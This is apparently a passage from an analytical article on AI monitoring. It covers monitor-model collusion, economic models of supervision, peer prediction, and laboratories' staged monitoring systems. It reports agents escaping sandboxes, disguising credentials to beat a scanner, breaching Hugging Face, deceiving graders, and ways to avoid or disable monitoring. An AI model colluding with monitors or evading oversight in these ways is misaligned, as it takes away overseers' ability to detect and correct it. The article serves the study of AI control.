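The chance that a monitor is misaligned can be low while p is high. Suppose the developer thinks the model and the monitor each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that two misaligned models would always collude. If the monitor's aims are independent of the model's, p is 10% and the strong monitor catches 72% of bad acts. The developer most needs an honest monitor when the model is misaligned, but a monitor that is a copy of the model would then be misaligned too, so p is 100% and it catches none.

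Most pairs are somewhere in between. Two models from the same company may have learned from similar data and similar rewards, so whatever went wrong with one could have gone wrong with the other. If ρ is the correlation between misalignment in the two models, then p = 0.1 + 0.9ρ in this example. The strong monitor remains better than the one that catches 40% up to a correlation of about 0.44. The developer can't estimate this correlation from how often the two models make the same ordinary mistakes, because models with different gaps in their knowledge could still have the same aim.

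Sharing an aim doesn't guarantee collusion. A model whose aim is a high reward for its own run might gain nothing by protecting another run of itself, but a model whose aim is some outcome in the world would benefit whichever copy brought it about. Two unrelated models with different aims might also benefit from protecting each other.

Khullar and colleagues describe collusion between copies of a model, where a monitor doesn't report an action because it infers that another copy of itself took it, as a hypothesis from earlier work. They also found that models rate their own actions leniently. A copy that passes bad work may be showing this leniency, so the developer shouldn't treat every such case as evidence of a hidden aim.

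### Repeated attempts and combined monitors

The 50% break-even point applies to a single bad act. A misaligned model might make several attempts, and the developer might need to catch only one to shut the model down. The trusted monitor then gets several chances to catch the model, while a colluding monitor misses every attempt. If an honest monitor's chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others, the break-even points are as follows.

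| Attempts | Trusted monitor catches 40% of acts | Trusted monitor catches 10% of acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% |

A monitor that catches 40% of acts has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one in ten attempts, so it is the better choice if a stronger monitor has even a 1% chance of colluding with the model. This calculation is probably too favourable to weak monitors, because their misses are unlikely to be independent. Later chances to catch the model also don't help if the first act does irreversible damage.

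A developer that can run both monitors can act on an alarm from either one instead of choosing between them. Even if the strong monitor colludes, the pair still catches the 40% that the trusted monitor would catch alone. If both had to agree, a colluding strong monitor would block every alarm, so the pair would catch nothing.

### Monitors with other objectives

A monitor's objectives can make it unreliable even if they don't include protecting the model. If it earns a reward for every alarm, it will report good work as well as bad. The developer can discourage this by penalising false alarms. A monitor that gains 9 points for a correct alarm and loses 1 for a false one does best to report whenever it estimates the chance of a fault at above 10%. However, this requires someone to establish which alarms are correct, which people often can't do in scalable oversight. Debate relies on a similar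 incentive, since the critic loses reward when a bad solution passes.

A monitor that shares the reward for the agent's output has the opposite problem, because stopping the agent reduces that reward. It would under-report any agent's faults, so pairing it with a different agent wouldn't help.

An indifferent monitor has no reason either to lie or to look carefully. Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) distinguishes supervisors who misreport what they found from those who are paid to stop looking. It finds that an employer can ignore the second kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. But an indifferent monitor might neglect its work even without a payment.

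A developer can test for most of these problems by giving the monitor work whose quality the developer already knows. A monitor that over-reports will raise false alarms on good work, and one that under-reports or doesn't look will miss faults that the developer has planted. A colluding monitor is harder to expose because, if it could tell planted faults from real ones, it could report the planted ones and pass the real ones.

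Shah and colleagues nevertheless consider testing especially useful against collusion, because a monitor has to overlook a bad behaviour reliably to protect it. If it overlooks the behaviour only half the time, the other half will probably expose the model. Suppose the colluding monitor in the earlier example can recognise only 30% of real bad acts as real and has to treat the rest as possible tests. It would still catch 56% of bad acts, more than the trusted monitor's 40%. Shah and colleagues suggest making planted faults by slightly changing real data, so that they are hard to recognise as tests. To make it harder for the model and monitor to coordinate, they also suggest rewording the model's output and removing irrelevant information before the monitor reads it.

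Their simplest proposal is to use monitors that are incapable of collusion. A developer could check this by testing whether a monitor understands its own situation and can reason strategically. But these abilities may also help a monitor recognise a subtle plan. A developer that selects monitors for lacking them may therefore get weaker monitors, and the strongest monitor it can trust on these grounds won't improve as its other models do.

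### What it costs to buy an honest report

Since the 1980s, economists have studied supervisors who collude with the people they supervise. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an early version of a paper he published in 1986, models a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one of his examples, these are a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The employer sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the engineer's pay is the same whatever the report says, the engineer has no reason to lie. The employer can then set the worker's pay as if it had done the inspection itself. This works partly because Tirole takes the engineer's effort as given, so flat pay does not weaken the inspection.

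Fixed pay is no longer enough if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Suppose a report of a faulty piece costs the worker 100, so the worker would pay up to 100 to keep the fault out of the report. The Nobel Prize committee (2014), in its background paper on Tirole's work, discusses two remedies in the similar case of a regulator and the firm it regulates. The authority can reward the regulator for revealing damaging information, but the reward has to exceed the largest bribe the firm would offer, which here means more than 100. Or the authority can reduce what the firm gains from concealment. If a report cost the worker only 30, a reward just above 30 would be enough, but the worker would also have less reason to take care.

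A reward creates a further problem when the worker and the engineer can agree in advance to share their pay. If a reported fault costs the worker 100 and earns the engineer 100, they lose nothing together, so the worker has no reason to avoid faults. If their joint pay falls with each reported fault, the engineer will report none. In Tirole's example, the employer therefore can't get useful information from the engineer at any price and would do better not to hire one.

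This result is so extreme because the employer never observes anything related to quality. If it eventually did, it could tie the engineer's pay to what it observed. A developer could likewise reward monitors based on faults discovered later, but this is little use if the first fault discovered is a disaster.

Tirole also cites evidence of collusion. The sociologist Michel Crozier found that foremen in a French accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, and that managers struggled to get information about the shops from the foremen. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce collusive arrangements, which might explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also expects organisations to rely on impersonal rules, because they can't safely leave much to a supervisor's discretion.

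Some of this applies to AI models. A developer can use impersonal rules, such as denying an agent access to certain tools whatever its monitor reports. Rotating monitors might disrupt an understanding two models had built up over time, but two copies of the same model would share aims from the start.

The most important difference is that Tirole's supervisor cares only about income and must be bribed to collude, while a monitor that shares the model's aim wants the bad act to succeed and needs no bribe. To get an honest report, the developer would have to offer something the monitor values more, without knowing what that is. Ray's contracts don't address this, because Ray's supervisor can't make a false report. Another difference is that training rewards, unlike wages, can change what a model wants. Rewarding honest reports might produce a monitor that is honest without further reward, or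 one that is honest only when it expects someone to check.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Even if a developer can't check an answer, it can compare it with other models' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply an economic method called peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing any other answer and then after reading a second model's. The second model's score is

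log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

The score is high if reading the second answer made the first one easier to predict. Nobody needs to know the correct answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their honest answers will agree 82% of the time. If the expert knows this, then after reading one model's answer it raises its estimate that the other will give the same answer from 50% to 82%. When both models are honest, each earns an average score of 0.22. If one gives the opposite of what it believes while the other stays honest, the dishonest model's average score falls to −0.75.

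If both models reverse their answers, they still agree 82% of the time and each still earns 0.22. Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that honest answering is an equilibrium when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium earns more. But the example shows that joint deception can earn just as much. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems cover models that deceive on their own, and that collusion needs further research. Peer prediction may therefore be weakest when the participants are copies with a shared aim.

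Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using the method. Their second theorem relaxes it if there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs come from the same distribution. The number required can be large. Suppose models' probabilities for an answer differ by at most a factor of 2.7, and learning one answer changes the probability of another by at most the same factor. For a four-option question, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. A smaller pool might still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

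The experiments are more encouraging. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer prediction, with an expert model of only 135 million parameters, to choose which answers to reward in further training. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, more than using a model with 7 billion parameters as an ordinary judge did.

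Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, using experts of different sizes. Peer prediction told the two versions apart better as the size gap between the participants and the expert widened, and it worked even when the participants were more than 100 times larger. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. When the researchers combined several experts, giving the smaller ones more weight usually worked best.

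This pattern probably doesn't hold for monitoring in general. If it did, a developer would have little reason to use a strong monitor. The deceptive models were following instructions to deceive, and the researchers measured the capability gap by number of parameters. The questions also had checkable answers, although peer prediction didn't use them. To monitor an agent this way, a developer would need other models to do the same work independently, and would then have to judge whether differences in their work reflected dishonesty or a different but acceptable approach.

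### The previous generation as judge

Shah and colleagues discuss another way to get a fairly strong monitor. A developer training a new model can use the previous generation, which it has already aligned, as the judge. The judge would be less capable than the new model but much more capable than a monitor too weak to scheme. This approach applies nested oversight to successive generations. One reason to keep the steps small, according to *Safety Cases* (2024), is to avoid an extreme change in the tasks the models face.

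Suppose the previous-generation model, if honest, would catch 65% of the new model's bad acts. It is then a better choice than the trusted monitor, which catches 40%, if its chance of colluding is below 38%. A copy of the new model would catch more when honest, so it beats the trusted monitor if its chance of colluding is below 50%. But the developer has had longer to study the older model, and may have better reason to believe that its chance of colluding is low.

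According to Shah and colleagues, this approach suits the first line of defence, which tries to prevent misalignment. If the previous generation is aligned, it should do its best to judge its successor. The approach doesn't automatically work for the second line of defence, which has to limit the harm if a model is misaligned. Those safeguards depend on what the model does, so ones designed for a misaligned coding agent won't necessarily protect against a misaligned judge.

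One objection is that no generation so far has been fully aligned. A judge with a fault may reward the same fault in its successor, which then judges the next model. If each generation has a 5% chance of becoming misaligned, and misalignment always passes to the next, there is a 77% chance that the model is still aligned after five generations.

Faults need not accumulate this way, because a more capable model may also be better at finding situations where models misbehave, which the developer can then use to train its successor. If half of misaligned generations had an aligned successor, the chance in the same example would level off at about 91%. Which of the two cases is more realistic depends largely on whether anyone outside the chain can find faults, since a misaligned judge may not try to correct them.

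Even an honest judge can't tell whether the training it guided has worked. If bad behaviour disappears, the new model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge can't detect. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend assessing a model with different techniques from those used to train it. A developer that used its previous model as the judge in training shouldn't rely on that judge to decide whether the new model is safe.

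## Which monitors the laboratories use on their own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI prioritized capability over trustworthiness when choosing a monitor for its own agents. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to check the coding agents its staff were using. The monitor read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and passed the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

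This is the purest form of assortative pairing, because the best model available checks agents that may be copies of it. One of the researchers involved accepted that collusion was a concern, but defended the choice because the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came mostly from agents' eagerness to finish a task, or to seem to have finished it. An agent with that motive has little reason to protect another run of itself. OpenAI also had several monitors, some of them older models, read each record.

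### Monitors that can stop an agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent while it works, so it can prevent actions that a monitor reporting afterwards can't. OpenAI built it for an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. When a scanner blocked it from using a credential, it disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

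Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so the new monitor reads the whole session so far. If the model seems to be getting round a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not name the monitor or publish a detection rate or false alarm rate. Any such rate would have been approximate, because the model does not always do the same thing in a replay.

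OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a monitor that acts earlier still. In its "auto-review" mode, described in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, a second model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out, then blocks the action or asks the user. This can prevent harm altogether, but the second model would never examine a harmful sequence made up of actions that need no special permission.

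### Weaker monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic uses monitors that are weaker than the models they check, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The monitors read transcripts of internal use after it has taken place. Anthropic maintains that the monitors have access to most of its high-risk internal use, but gives no percentages.

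For some traffic, Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample. If an agent misbehaves in one transcript, even a perfect monitor has only a 1 in 500 chance of catching it. If the agent misbehaves in 100 transcripts, the chance that a monitor reads at least one of them is 18%. The cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models accessed real systems without permission were part of this traffic.

David Rein of METR, an outside reviewer, tested part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March 2026 and found that very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors. METR later reviewed the August report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. A weak monitor costs less and may be easier to trust, but it loses much of that advantage if simple tricks fool it. Rein's tests don't show whether a stronger monitor would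 have resisted the same tricks.

Diario TI reports that Google DeepMind has also described a layered system that depends on reading its agents' reasoning. The system fits the two-stage arrangement Shah and colleagues favoured in 2025.

### Assigning the strong monitor by suspicion

OpenAI now monitors in stages too. A monitor that uses little compute screens everything, and stronger ones examine only what it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) names four layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the first three work.

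The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI sets them to miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms. In the second layer, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, the third layer, an investigative agent, reads the available transcripts, reconstructs what happened, and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the findings with network records, according to Diario TI. People respond to the cases that remain.

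Under fixed pairing, a strong monitor mostly reviews one model's harmless work and never reviews another model's suspicious work. Staged monitoring sends suspicious work from any model to the strong monitor, so the developer doesn't have to choose which model to pair it with.

A model's capability still affects how much of its work is monitored. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires staged monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. For GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. More capable models therefore get more monitoring from the same monitors, which is close to the part of Ray's conclusion that still holds when a developer can copy its monitor.

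Another advantage of the probes is that they don't depend on what the model writes down. Astra often leaves useful evidence out of its reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. But the later layers still read that reasoning, so if a probe flags a model that has written very little, the reviewer may have no evidence to confirm the suspicion.

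OpenAI named its monitor in March but not in its July or August accounts.

| System | Monitor | What it reads | What it covers | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal coding (March) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | The agent's full record and reasoning | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Afterwards |
| OpenAI, long-running model (July) | Not named | The whole session so far | Limited internal use of one model | During the session |
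| OpenAI, auto-review | Not named | Actions that need special permission | Codex sessions in that mode | Before the action |
| OpenAI, staged monitoring (August) | Not named | Internal activity, then actions and reasoning | Tool-using training and evaluations from Sol's level up; all tool use by Astra | Aims to alert within 30 minutes of a flag |
| Anthropic, internal use (August) | Models weaker than the agents | Transcripts | Share not published; 0.2% of some traffic | Afterwards |

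### What staged monitoring costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100,000 records of agents' work and that 100 of them contain misbehaviour. A strong reviewer costs $1 per record, catches 90% of the bad records and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. A cheap screen costs one cent per record and flags 95% of the bad records and 10% of the good ones. The developer sends the reviewer every record the screen flags and, as OpenAI does, a random 5% of the rest. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

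| | Reviewer reads everything | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Records the reviewer reads | 100,000 | 14,581 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $15,581 |
| Bad records caught | 90 | 86 |
| False alarms | 999 | 145 |

Screening first costs 84% less but catches about four fewer bad records. It also leaves staff with fewer false alarms to handle, because both monitors must wrongly flag a good record to raise one. With the original $100,000, the developer could pay for a reviewer costing nearly $6.80 per record. If that reviewer caught 98% of the bad records it read, the system would catch 93, more than the original reviewer caught by reading everything.

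The reviewer can only judge the records that reach it. If a more capable model hid its misbehaviour well enough that the screen flagged only half of it, at most 53 of the 100 bad records would reach the reviewer, however good the reviewer was. The choice of cheap monitor for the screen therefore matters a great deal in a staged system, because a better reviewer helps less with models whose misbehaviour the screen often misses.

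The random sample gives the developer some warning of this. In the same example, it would contain two or three of the bad records the screen missed. Since the sample is one-twentieth of what the screen passed, the developer could infer that the screen missed roughly 50.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. That is far less than the reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew* needed to check every action.

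OpenAI skips the probes for its frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic and sends that work straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes the decision to the probes' sensitivity. The probes may flag so much of this work that screening it first would save little.

The last stages are expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence from the July incident, which included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on analysing the agents' messages to each other. At that price, investigating a million transcripts would cost $300 million, and investigating one in every 10,000 of them would cost $30,000.

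### What the Hugging Face incident showed about coverage

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a strong monitor to read its agents' reasoning for some time, but mainly in internal coding, and had paid less attention to research work such as evaluations.

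OpenAI later tried its monitors on the records of the incident. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay with the expanded staged system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

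The replay overstates how well the new system works, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened. The result for auto-review is better evidence that monitor strength was not the problem, since OpenAI was already using auto-review in its products. The agents were also easier to catch because, as OpenAI found, they were very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. A monitor that can catch such agents might still miss one that left its plans out of its reasoning.

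A better monitor wouldn't have helped either unless someone acted on its alarms. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which staff traced to the same kind of evaluation. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Under OpenAI's new rule, teams that receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

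Business Today also reports that a model in training reached the live internet in September through a configuration error. The expanded system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The training run was still under way, so staff had a chance to limit what followed.

Fast responses are harder to sustain across all of a laboratory's work. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million harmless records, staff would have 1,000 false alarms to deal with, which would take 500 hours at 30 minutes each.

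Diario TI reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach people only during working hours, and that OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. A monitor can therefore read all of an agent's work without anyone promptly learning what it found.

### How complete the coverage is

Coverage can also be lower than a developer believes. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to estimate how much of the agents' work the system monitored and to find out whether an agent could disable it. According to Diario TI, about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was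 unmonitored.

If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour it reads but reads only 90% of the traffic, it catches 81% overall. Raising either coverage or the catch rate alone to 99.9% would increase this to about 90%, but raising coverage is probably much easier.

This calculation assumes that misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. That may be too generous, because the testers also found ways for an agent to avoid or switch off its monitoring. An agent could then confine its misbehaviour to unmonitored traffic. For instance, the system checked an agent's work when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that never did so could put off the check indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these weaknesses, and it is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier training and internal Codex use.

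By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Alarms that affect training

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company's researchers also track how often monitors flag misbehaviour over the course of a training run, and use this when deciding whether to continue or change the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

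This makes a monitor's blind spots more harmful. If a developer abandons the runs that produce many alarms and keeps the ones that produce few, some of the models it keeps will behave better, but others may misbehave only in ways the monitor can't detect. The pressure is much weaker than rewarding a model directly for satisfying its monitor, which taught Baker and colleagues' model to hide its intentions, but it can also favor models that evade the monitor. Anthropic searches its training data for cheating with a separate monitor, which it keeps partly out of this process by not training its models against that monitor's verdicts.
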